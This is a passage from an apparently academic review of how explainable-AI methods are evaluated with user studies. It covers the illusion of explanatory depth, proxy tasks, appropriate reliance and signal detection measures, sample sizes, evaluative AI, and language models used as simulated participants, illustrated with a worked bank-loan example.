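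A study of medical images by staff at the US Food and Drug Administration has the same limit. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes four criteria: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. It tests the first three on two methods that produce saliency maps (heatmaps). The researchers used a model that detects breast lesions and 150 synthetic X-rays. Half of the X-rays contained a lesion in a known place, so a program could measure how well each heatmap matched it. One method, Ablation CAM, did much better than the other, Eigen CAM. The heatmaps also changed noticeably when the researchers varied the radiation dose or rotated the image, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. The study did not evaluate usefulness, the only criterion that requires doctors to make decisions with the heatmaps.

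Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when a heatmap misses the lesion, either the explanation method has failed or it has correctly shown that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. A plausibility score rates the explanation as bad in both cases.

### Ratings and the illusion of explanatory depth

People are poor judges of what they understand, although asking them is the most obvious way to find out. Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed measures of satisfaction, trust and self-assessed understanding, which researchers usually collect with questionnaires. In a typical item, people rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that they understand how the AI made its recommendation. Designers still have good reason to care about the answers, since people who dislike an explanation may not read it.

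In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zippers, locks and helicopters. People gave themselves fairly high ratings at first, but much lower ones after trying to explain step by step how each device worked. Their ratings dropped again after a diagnostic question, such as how to pick the lock or how a helicopter moves from hovering to forward flight. People tend to believe they understand how something works better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion also occurs for natural processes such as tides and earthquakes, but usually not for facts, procedures or stories.

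Participants also read an expert's explanation of each device. They then judged that their understanding had been shallow at first and had become much deeper. A study of explainable AI that collects ratings straight after an explanation measures people's new confidence before anyone has tested whether it is justified.

Michael Chromik and colleagues also found the illusion in people who used an AI system that predicts whether borrowers will default. Romain Cadario and colleagues asked people to explain how either a doctor or an AI system decides whether a skin blemish might be cancerous. Trying to explain the doctor's decision made people realise how little they knew, but trying to explain the AI's decision did this less. People may have overrated their understanding of the AI less to begin with. Still, a designer can't assume that asking users to explain the system in their own words will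 correct their overconfidence.

People who engage with an explanation can believe they understand it even when it contains no useful information. For example, "The bank refused you because its system assessed your application and did not approve it" has the form of an explanation but gives no reason. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites a study of such "placebic" explanations by Malin Eiband and colleagues as evidence of this. Deena Weisberg and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2008, when non-experts found bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying if they included irrelevant neuroscience. Forum answers also got higher ratings when they were better articulated.

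Confidence is no better as a measure. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, a 2020 paper by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, cites an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which more confident participants tended to perform worse. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose slightly over the stages, but the explanation did not make them more accurate.

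### Predicting the system's answers

Forward simulation tests people rather than relying on self-assessment. They see an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. A bank's chat system uses forward simulation when it asks an applicant whether one missed payment would have been acceptable.

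People who can predict a system's output may still not know when to trust it. A loan officer who has memorised a lending system's formula can predict every decision but still not know which approved applicants will default. Forward simulation also forces people to study the explanations, which they could ignore when making a real decision, because they cannot predict the system's output otherwise.

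Buçinca and colleagues tested whether this matters. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and simulated an AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, an artificial task used in place of the real decision. They knew the meal's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. 65 of them saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw only the answers and 18 had no help. Everyone who got explanations saw both kinds, each for half of the meals.

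| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (maximum 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the fat content** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (maximum 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

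People preferred the similar plates when they had to predict the AI's answer and the ingredient list when they had to decide for themselves. A designer who relied on the prediction experiment would therefore have chosen an explanation that real users liked less. Following the real users' preference would have meant choosing the ingredient list, even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredients took more effort to think about, so people who did not have to study them accepted the AI's answer. They repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

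The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests, though. Over all 24 meals, the two kinds of explanation led to about equally accurate decisions, and predictions in the proxy task were also equally accurate. The proxy task did not show the difference on the AI's mistakes. When the AI's explanation was wrong, people predicted its answer correctly 40% of the time with similar plates and 41% with ingredients.

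A third study showed that the method of measurement can change the result. Eleven people judged the meals while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues believe that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them than they otherwise would when making a decision.

### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

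If the purpose of an explanation is to improve decisions, researchers can count how many decisions people get right. In the second meal experiment, people were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with the AI's answers and 74% with answers and explanations. The gain from adding explanations is uncertain, because only 19 people saw the answers alone and the statistical test seems to have treated answers from the same person as independent. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 75%.

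Accuracy alone does not show how people used the advice. Researchers also measure appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose an AI advises a bank's loan officers on whether applicants will repay, and its yes-or-no advice is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice followed | 70% (56 of 80) | 85% (68 of 80) |
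| Wrong advice followed | 50% (10 of 20) | 75% (15 of 20) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 73 |

The company that sells the system could truthfully advertise that explanations raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. A critic could reply, also truthfully, that the officers now accept one and a half times as many wrong answers. The bank's accountant might add that the AI alone would be 80% accurate.

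None of these figures shows that the explanations are good. The officers became more willing to follow any advice, and their accuracy rose because most of the advice was right. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice shrank from 20 percentage points to 10, so they became worse at telling the two apart.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, recommend signal detection theory for separating these effects. It uses two measures:

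d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of right advice that the loan officers follow, and F is the share of wrong advice they follow. Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 85% becomes about 1.04. A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower c means they follow advice more readily. With explanations, d′ falls from 0.52 to 0.36, and c falls from −0.26 to −0.86.

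If the AI were right in only half of the cases and the officers behaved the same way, explanations would reduce their accuracy from 60% to 55%. Explanations would have no net effect on accuracy if the AI were right 62.5% of the time. In the original example, explanations prevent 12 rejections of right advice and cause 5 acceptances of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice costs the bank more than 2.4 times as much as rejecting right advice, explanations leave it worse off despite the higher accuracy.

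If an explanation helped officers recognise the AI's mistakes, so that they followed 85% of its right advice but only 25% of its wrong advice, they would make 83 correct decisions, more than the AI alone.

Reporting appropriate reliance as one number can hide whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In a yes-or-no task, the share of cases in which people either follow right advice or reject wrong advice is the same as their accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the researchers analysed right and wrong advice separately, they found no evidence that explanations helped people tell the difference. In an exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people followed right predictions more often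 than wrong ones, especially when they saw the prediction alone. Explanations increased agreement, but much of the increase seems to have been in agreement with wrong predictions.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and reports situations in which explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers. People may also check an AI's answer more when they have something to check it against. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, 64% of the 208 participants opened both source documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Some said that comparing the AI's explanation with the sources helped them spot mistakes in its reasoning. The loan formula's list of contributions doesn't allow this kind of comparison, because an officer can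 check the arithmetic but not whether the applicant will repay.

### Pooled results on decisions

Decision-support researchers long assumed that explanations would improve decisions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, presents this as generally agreed and quotes a 2004 paper to that effect. Experiments soon cast doubt on this assumption. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), for example, people tended to make better decisions with an AI's predictions, but explanations of those predictions did not help further.

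*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the latest pooled analysis, covers 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people without help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given AI advice alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect of explanations may be even smaller.

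Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and examples. If people understand contrasts better, as Miller's review suggests, one might have expected counterfactuals to lead to better decisions. However, the articles covered many tasks, and averaging across them could hide an advantage in some.

People working with an AI also often do worse than the AI alone, like the loan officers who scored 73 when the AI alone would have scored 80. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis not limited to studies of explanations, found that people working with AI performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

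Such comparisons do not measure what people learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that explanations could teach people which features of a case matter and when to rely on the AI. A loan officer might become better at judging applicants after a month of reading explanations, even if no single explanation improved the decision it came with. Researchers would have to test the officer without the AI to detect this.

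### Evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

Miller concluded from such results that the recommendation itself is part of the problem. He describes two imaginary friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller thinks current systems are like Bluster and should be more like Prudence, whose approach he calls evaluative AI.

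Miller's first reason is that recommendations take control away from the person who has to decide. They also fit badly with how people make decisions. He draws on research by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. A doctor wants to know which disease would account for the patient's symptoms, but the usual explanation describes why the AI produced its diagnosis.

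The proposal partly revises Miller's earlier advice. He now describes contrastive explanation as a way to persuade people to accept the machine's answer, because it offers only evidence for that answer and against the others. A doctor who asks "why not influenza?" learns why the system rejected influenza but gets no help in checking whether that was a mistake.

Miller limits evaluative AI to medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. It suits a loan officer better than a refused applicant. The bank has already decided, and the applicant wants to know why, so they still need an everyday explanation.

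At a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 said they would prefer Bluster. This is weak evidence that Prudence would lead to better decisions, because preferences predicted performance poorly in the meal experiment. Miller himself describes later experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on ways to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, such as having them decide first. These methods reduced overreliance slightly but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least.

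Other researchers have begun to build on the idea. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) uses it to analyse a long-term case study in a clinic. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose basing it on computational argumentation, in which programs work with arguments for and against a claim. Their position paper, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, sets out a research agenda.

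Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran what they believe was the first controlled comparison. Their system calculates a weight of evidence for each feature x and each hypothesis h:

weight = log [ P(x if h is true) ÷ P(x if h is false) ]

Suppose that 40% of the people who defaulted on past loans had missed two payments, compared with 10% of those who repaid. Two missed payments then have a weight of log(0.4 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.39 with natural logarithms, for the hypothesis that an applicant will default. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. A feature half as common among defaulters as among those who repaid would have a weight of about −0.69.

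In the experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw evidence for and against all three prices but no answer. All three groups took about the same time. The Brier score in the table rises when people are confident in wrong answers or unsure of right ones, so lower is better.

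| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence without the answer | Evidence on all prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on all prices had significantly better Brier scores than the other two groups. Compared with people who saw the model's answer, they agreed with far fewer of its mistakes and rejected only slightly more of its right answers. But a Brier score can improve through more appropriate confidence as well as more correct answers.

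The researchers had also chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow the model less. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, and every rejection of a wrong answer led to the right price, showing the model's answer would produce more correct decisions whenever the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

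In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those given evidence on all prices mentioned it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when the evidence for two prices was about equal. But evidence, like recommendations, can mislead. For one house, all the evidence on a medium price was positive, and everyone chose medium although the price was actually high.

Benk and Miller found no such advantage. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation or with tools for exploring other interpretations. Another group had only evidence to explore, and a control group had no AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5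 seconds per decision, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds.

Benk and Miller did find a difference in c, which here measures how much evidence people needed before they said that a theme was present. Compared with the control group, a recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. People who knew more about the task were no less affected. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because researchers who measure only accuracy would miss it.

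It is less clear that the shift was harmful. The baseline for c in their analysis was 1.16, where 0 is neutral, so people were already very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. In a word puzzle, missing a theme is no better than imagining one. But Benk and Miller are thinking of forensic analysts, who risk accusing an innocent person if they accept too little evidence. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would also want its officers to require strong evidence before predicting that someone will repay.

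## Designing a user study that can test a criterion

Suppose a researcher wants to test contrast as a criterion for explaining loan refusals, and has chosen to measure how well people predict the bank's decisions on other applications. At each step of the study's design, a common mistake can produce a result that has little to do with contrast.

### Changing nothing but the contrast

An experiment that compares "the bank would have approved you with an income of 66,000" with "the bank refused you because your income is 40,000" varies the information as well as the wording, because only the contrastive sentence reveals an income that would have been enough. The drink-driving experiment had this problem, although its materials were carefully matched in other ways. Warren and colleagues generated 2,000 imaginary drinkers, picked one at random and changed one feature in steps (15 kg for weight,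 for example) until the app's answer changed. They repeated this until they had 80 cases, half of them over the limit and 16 for each feature. Half of each group practised on 40 of the cases and took the test on the other 40, and the rest did the reverse, so an easy set of cases could not favour one group.

A study can hold information constant by keeping the same sentences and changing the question. For example, the applicant could ask either why the bank approved the colleague, who differs from the applicant only in having a clean payment record, or why it approved the sister, who differs only in having a higher income.

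| Question | "You missed two payments" | "You earn 40,000" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did you approve my colleague and not me? | Contrastive | Not contrastive |
| Why did you approve my sister and not me? | Not contrastive | Contrastive |

All four combinations give the applicant one true fact that counted towards the refusal. If contrast helps, each sentence should work better with the question for which it is contrastive. If people just find missed payments more convincing than income, the left column will do better as a whole, which can be told apart from an effect of contrast. Participants must not see the other person's record, or they could find the difference without an explanation.

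Presentation can also distort a comparison. Lago and colleagues describe a study in which people took 140% longer with a diagram called a structured attention graph than with ordinary heatmaps. When the researchers added interactive arrows that pointed out similar images, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%. Anyone who had tested only the original diagram might have rejected the method because of its layout.

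Longer explanations also got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46) in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* by Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026). The study had a language model write explanations of film recommendations in 18 versions and showed five of the versions to 216 people. Explanations that were harder to read got higher ratings too.

Explanations are easiest to match when researchers write them by hand, but then they test sentences that no real system produced. Kuhl and colleagues object that real methods sometimes generate unhelpful explanations, which users would also encounter, so they used a program to generate every counterfactual in the Alien Zoo. Handwritten explanations are reasonable for testing contrast in general, but testing a particular method requires that method's own output.

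### Comparison groups

Including a group that gets no explanations shows whether explanations help at all. A second group can get empty explanations, like the placebic ones in Eiband and colleagues' study, to show whether the content matters. A third can get explanations in another format that the bank might use instead. Many studies include only the group without explanations, or none of the three.

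The film study shows the value of including an empty explanation for comparison. For one version, the language model was given the film and told that the reader was a lay person and that the explanation should make the system transparent. It had no information about the viewer's tastes or how the system had chosen the film, so it made up reasons. This version got the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5. Explanations based on the viewer's real history got 3.49, a respectable score on its own but no better than the score for invented reasons. The version based only on how the system had chosen the film got the lowest rating, 3.12, perhaps partly because it was much the shortest, at about 28 words.

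Comparison groups should also take about the same time. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an online study about credit limits, participants in the baseline condition took 10.1 minutes on average, while those with a conversational guide took 16.2. Any advantage of the guide over the baseline could come from the six extra minutes. Another condition disclosed the scope of the explanations without a conversation and took 15.7 minutes, so it is a much fairer comparison for the guide.

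Researchers can also show both kinds of explanation to the same people, so that differences between individuals don't affect the comparison. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) had 166 people compare two formats side by side. This shows which format people would choose, but a refused applicant gets only one explanation and has nothing to compare it with. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), a study of judgements about trust between members of an online network, participants answered 12 questions twice, once with an explanation and once without, so second thoughts could improve an answer without any help from the explanation. The study did spread explanations from several language models across three questionnaires, so that no one model's style could account for the result. For the loan experiment, the safest choice is to give each person only one kind of explanation.

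### Choosing the participants

Paid online workers are the easiest participants to recruit. Kuhl and colleagues collected data from 90 of them in five days. They accepted only workers with a special qualification and an approval rate of at least 99% for earlier work. This keeps out careless participants but also selects people who follow instructions unusually well.

Online workers may know too little or too much to represent the people a study is about. In *Explanation Navigator*, 81% of participants had less than moderate familiarity with applying for a credit limit, so they could stand in for first-time applicants but not for loan officers. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* used 166 participants to represent online shoppers, and 43% of them reported high familiarity with AI while only 1% reported low familiarity. Student volunteers can be even less typical of the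 public. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 students, most of whom used language models frequently.

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies, of which 152 tested only lay users. In 107 of those 152, they found no sign that researchers had asked participants whether they had a technical background, although earlier studies had found that such a background changes how people respond to explanations. Most of the 107 papers still drew conclusions about users or people in general.

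People who have actually been refused a loan differ from all these groups. They know their own payment record, have a reason to look for mistakes and may be upset. Loan officers would notice an implausible explanation sooner, but they are few and busy. Because both groups are hard to recruit, a researcher could develop the materials with online workers and then repeat the main comparison with a smaller number of real applicants. If that smaller group is large enough to give a reliable result, a different outcome would suggest that contrast helps only some readers.

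### Treating explanations as a sample

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about contrastive explanations in general, not just the ones they wrote. They therefore need a sample of explanations as well as a sample of people, and adding people does not make up for having few explanations.

Suppose that explanations of the same kind differ in average rating, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on a 5-point scale. If the researcher draws k contrastive explanations and k others, the choice of explanations alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of

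0.5 × √(2 ÷ k)

With 3 explanations of each kind, the standard error is 0.41 points, however many people take part. A gap of 0.8 could then easily arise because one set happened to contain better sentences. With 30 of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.13. Writing both versions for the same applicants reduces it further, because differences between the applicants cancel out. The remaining variation is in how much contrast helps from case to case.

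Few studies use so many scenarios or explanations. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* used six scenarios, and Zemla and colleagues' forum study used 24 explanations. Wardatzky and colleagues showed people 20 explanations of each version, with about 17 people rating each one. In each Alien Zoo experiment, all players fed aliens under the same hidden rule, so recruiting more players would not show whether counterfactuals help with other rules. Kuhl and colleagues did try two rules, with partly different results.

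The analysis also has to reflect the design. A statistical model that allows for variation between explanations as well as between people supports conclusions about new explanations. Treating every answer as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Tests on machines have the same problem. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked language models to classify images from a few examples and explain their answers. They asked only one question about each set of examples, because answers based on the same set would not have been independent.

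### Stakes and attention

Warren and colleagues paid participants £2.61 for about 28 minutes. Players in the Alien Zoo earned $3, and the five best in each experiment got an extra $1. Loan applicants have more reason than these participants to study an explanation, and perhaps also to reject one they dislike, because a refusal can decide whether they buy a van or move house.

No ethics committee would let researchers refuse people real loans for an experiment, but they can imitate some of the stakes with payment. For example, each participant could play a refused applicant, choose one change to the application and earn a bonus only if the bank's model then approves it. The bonus rewards participants for understanding the decision, whereas a fixed fee mainly rewards them for finishing.

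Measures that keep participants attentive can make a study less realistic. Kuhl and colleagues kept players on the feedback page for at least 10 seconds, but a bank can't make an applicant read for that long. Rules for excluding people can also distort the comparison. Kuhl and colleagues excluded players who kept choosing the same plants without improving, but these players may have been stuck rather than careless. Players without counterfactuals were probably more likely to get stuck, so the rule could remove more people from that group. It is safer to exclude people for failing a check unrelated to the explanation. The Alien Zoo also had such a check, which asked players to type in the current number of aliens.

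### How many people

The sample size depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. The standardised difference d is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). With two groups, they then need approximately

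people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Suppose people's prediction scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points:

| Difference to detect | d | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 points | 0.8 | 25 |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 63 |
| 3 points | 0.3 | 175 |
| 2 points | 0.2 | 393 |

Halving the difference multiplies the number of people by four. If everyone sees both kinds of explanation, the study usually needs fewer.

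Typical studies are far smaller. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a count by Kelly Caine of user studies at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. The median sample was 20 people, and three quarters of the studies had 46 or fewer. Two groups of 10 have 80% power to detect a difference only if d is about 1.25 or more, which would be at least 12.5 points in the example. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants, and only 6 of those 21 acknowledged the sample size as a limitation.

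Peters and Carman found that 88% of the 220 papers gave no reason for their sample size. In 68%, at least one conclusion went beyond the people studied, often by saying "people prefer" where "our participants preferred" would have been accurate. The papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples. In *Explanation Navigator*, a recent example, the researchers calculated that they needed about 53 people in each of six conditions to detect a medium-sized effect, and recruited 320.

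### Why a small study cannot refute a criterion

A study that finds no significant difference may have had too few participants. Warren and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, but participants given counterfactual explanations scored only 2.2 percentage points higher than those given causal ones. Their reported standard deviations make that an effect size (d) of about 0.26. Detecting it reliably would take more than 200 people per group. They had 41 and 43, so a real difference of this size would reach significance only about one time in five. Their results leave open whether contrast improves understanding, because they are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for counterfactuals to an advantage of about 5 points, which is as large as the whole gain over a bare description.

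*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) mistakes a non-significant result for evidence of a small difference. It tested a tool for explaining language models on 18 students and found a non-significant correlation of 0.30 between their prior experience and their comprehension scores. The paper calls this a "minimal performance gap" and takes it as a sign that the tool helped beginners keep up. With 18 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.7, so experienced students may have understood much more than beginners.

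Even Peters and Carman come close to this error. They report no evidence that quantitative papers with broader conclusions had larger samples, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061) and became significant when they left out papers that had not yet passed peer review.

A study counts against contrast only if it rules out every difference large enough to matter. The researcher could decide in advance that a gain of less than 3 points is too small to matter, then recruit enough people for the whole range of plausible values to fall below 3. A small study can also exaggerate the benefit of contrast when it finds one. With 42 people per group, only an observed d of about 0.43 or more is significant. If the true d is 0.26, every significant result in favour of contrast will overstate it by more than half.

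Measuring many things makes false positives more likely. Someone who tests six unrelated ratings at the 5% level has a 26% chance of at least one significant result even if contrast does nothing. Preregistration guards against this by committing researchers to their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of explanations that a language model wrote for technical charts, reports a validation study of 63 people followed by a preregistered study of 128. However, its outcomes are perceived understanding and perceived trust, and preregistration does not make either a measure of what people understood.

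Shared materials would let researchers combine results from different studies. The healthcare review found that most studies used their own questionnaires and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports that many user studies lack rigour, and calls for standard reporting guidelines and validated questionnaires. Kuhl and colleagues say that missing code, models and data make many experiments nearly impossible to repeat. They published all three for the Alien Zoo and have reused the game themselves.

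### Whether laboratory findings transfer

We may learn little about real loan applicants from even a large, careful experiment. Much of the research on everyday explanation uses stories a few sentences long, about events such as traffic accidents and fires. Readers know roughly how these happen and can fill in whatever the explanation leaves out. They cannot do this for a neural network, so an explanation that gives a single cause may mislead them about a model even if it would satisfy them in a story.

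Researchers can build this difference into the experiment. Besides the drink-driving task, Celar and Byrne used an unfamiliar one, in which participants used a chemical's pH, exposure limit and similar figures to judge whether it was safe. The Alien Zoo removes prior knowledge altogether. But its players can try out a suggestion within seconds and have 12 attempts, while a refused applicant may wait a year to try again. Kuhl and colleagues urge great caution in generalising beyond a study's purpose and audience.

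Culture may limit transfer as well. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 papers with user studies and found that most had sampled only Western populations and drawn conclusions about people in general. Warren and colleagues, for instance, accepted only native English speakers from six countries. In psychological experiments, Americans have tended to explain behaviour by a person's attitudes, character or beliefs, while participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited external factors such as social norms or economic circumstances.

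This bears on de Graaf and Malle's claim that people expect machines to explain themselves through beliefs and desires. One system in the review tells a student that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. An external explanation would be that the exercise had suited most users at that level. Peters and Carman knew of no study that had tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to internal and external explanations like these, so their concern is a well-founded hypothesis and not yet a finding about AI. They also class lists of important features as internal explanations, which is debatable because a missed payment, for example, enters the model's calculation but to the applicant is a fact about their own circumstances.

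### Language models in place of participants

Large samples cost money, so some researchers have begun to question language models instead of people. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici, Tim Miller and colleagues (2024) repeated Celar and Byrne's experiment with seven models in place of the participants. The models rated how helpful explanations were, predicted outcomes and stated their confidence. The best two reproduced 6 of the original study's 9 statistical outcomes. They did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence.

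Six matches out of nine could arise by chance. If each match were a coin toss, a model would get at least six right about a quarter of the time, and at least one of seven independent models would do so about 87% of the time. This is only a rough comparison, because the outcomes are not really coin tosses. The results also changed with the settings, such as whether a model could see its earlier answers. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues add that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

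Wardatzky and colleagues made a larger comparison, with 14 newer models rating the same kinds of film explanations as the 216 people. The table gives average ratings out of 5:

| What the writing model knew, besides the film | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reader is a lay person; aim for transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus the viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| The reader is a lay person, and the viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
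| The viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| How the system chose the film | 3.12 | 2.61 |

Both put the same version last, and the differences among the other four were small. The models were much worse at matching individual ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the closest model reached 0.45. But people hardly agreed with each other either, scoring 0.11 or less, so there was no single human opinion for a model to match.

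The models' ratings also varied too little. For one group of explanations, the standard deviation was 0.55, compared with 1.26 for people. A researcher who used the models' figure to choose a sample size would recruit about a fifth of the people needed. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared 30 people with a simulated participant and likewise found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from imitating people accurately.

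When models and people agree, they may share a weakness. Both gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer or harder to read, and neither reliably noticed invented reasons. Agreement also depends on which people the researchers ask. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues used a language model to score explanations on nine qualities and compared its scores with those of three researchers. The correlations were above 0.60 for six of the qualities. But a model that agrees with researchers about what is comprehensible may only automate the researchers' intuition, which Miller objected to relying on.

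Even a perfect match on ratings would not show that a model can stand in for people in a test of understanding, because people's ratings are a poor guide to what they understand. Having the model make the predictions itself does not solve the problem. Told that an applicant with three years in the job needs 34,000 plus 16,000 for each missed payment, a capable language model will work out that two missed payments require 66,000, but the study is supposed to find out whether an applicant would. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) notes that such excessive accuracy distorted earlier simulations of classic experiments. A useful substitute would have to make the mistakes people make, such as concluding that one missed payment would have been acceptable, and make them more often after the explanations that mislead people. To check this, researchers would need to compare the model's errors with people's,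 item by item, on experiments the model cannot have seen.

Simulation can help prepare a study with people. Rong and colleagues describe a method by Chen and colleagues that measures how much predictive information an explanation contains, to choose which explanations to test. They consider it unrealistic to replace people with this method, because cognitive biases also affect human decisions. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) also argues against replacing people and recommends treating language models as simulators. *UnexpectedParrots* tries out a questionnaire on simulated participants and examines their reasoning to check whether different groups understand a question the same way. In the loan study, such a pilot might show that some readers take "income" to mean pay after tax, which would distort their predictions about who earns enough.

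## Explanations that convince people but misdescribe the system

A well-run study could find that loan applicants like an explanation and think they understand it, even though it misdescribes the bank's model. This possibility is the main objection to any standard based on what people accept.

Suppose the bank changes its formula to subtract 1.5 points from anyone living in a certain postcode, and the refused applicant lives there. The applicant's score falls from −1.3 to −2.8. The bank writes, "We refused you because you missed two payments."

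The explanation is simple because it names one cause. It contrasts the applicant with typical customers, who have missed no payments. Missing payments is abnormal and was probably under the applicant's control. But even with no missed payments, the applicant would score −1.2, and the bank would still refuse.

Nobody at the bank needs to have intended this. Compare the applicant with the earlier average applicant, who earns 45,000, and suppose that person lives in another postcode. A feature attribution divides the gap of 3.55 points as follows:

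| Feature | Contribution | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | −1.6 | 45% |
| Postcode | −1.5 | 42% |
| Income | −0.25 | 7% |
| Years in job | −0.2 | 6% |

A program that keeps only the largest entry will drop the postcode. But changing either of the top two features alone does not reverse the refusal. The score rises to 0.3 only when both are changed.

### Why ratings miss the fault

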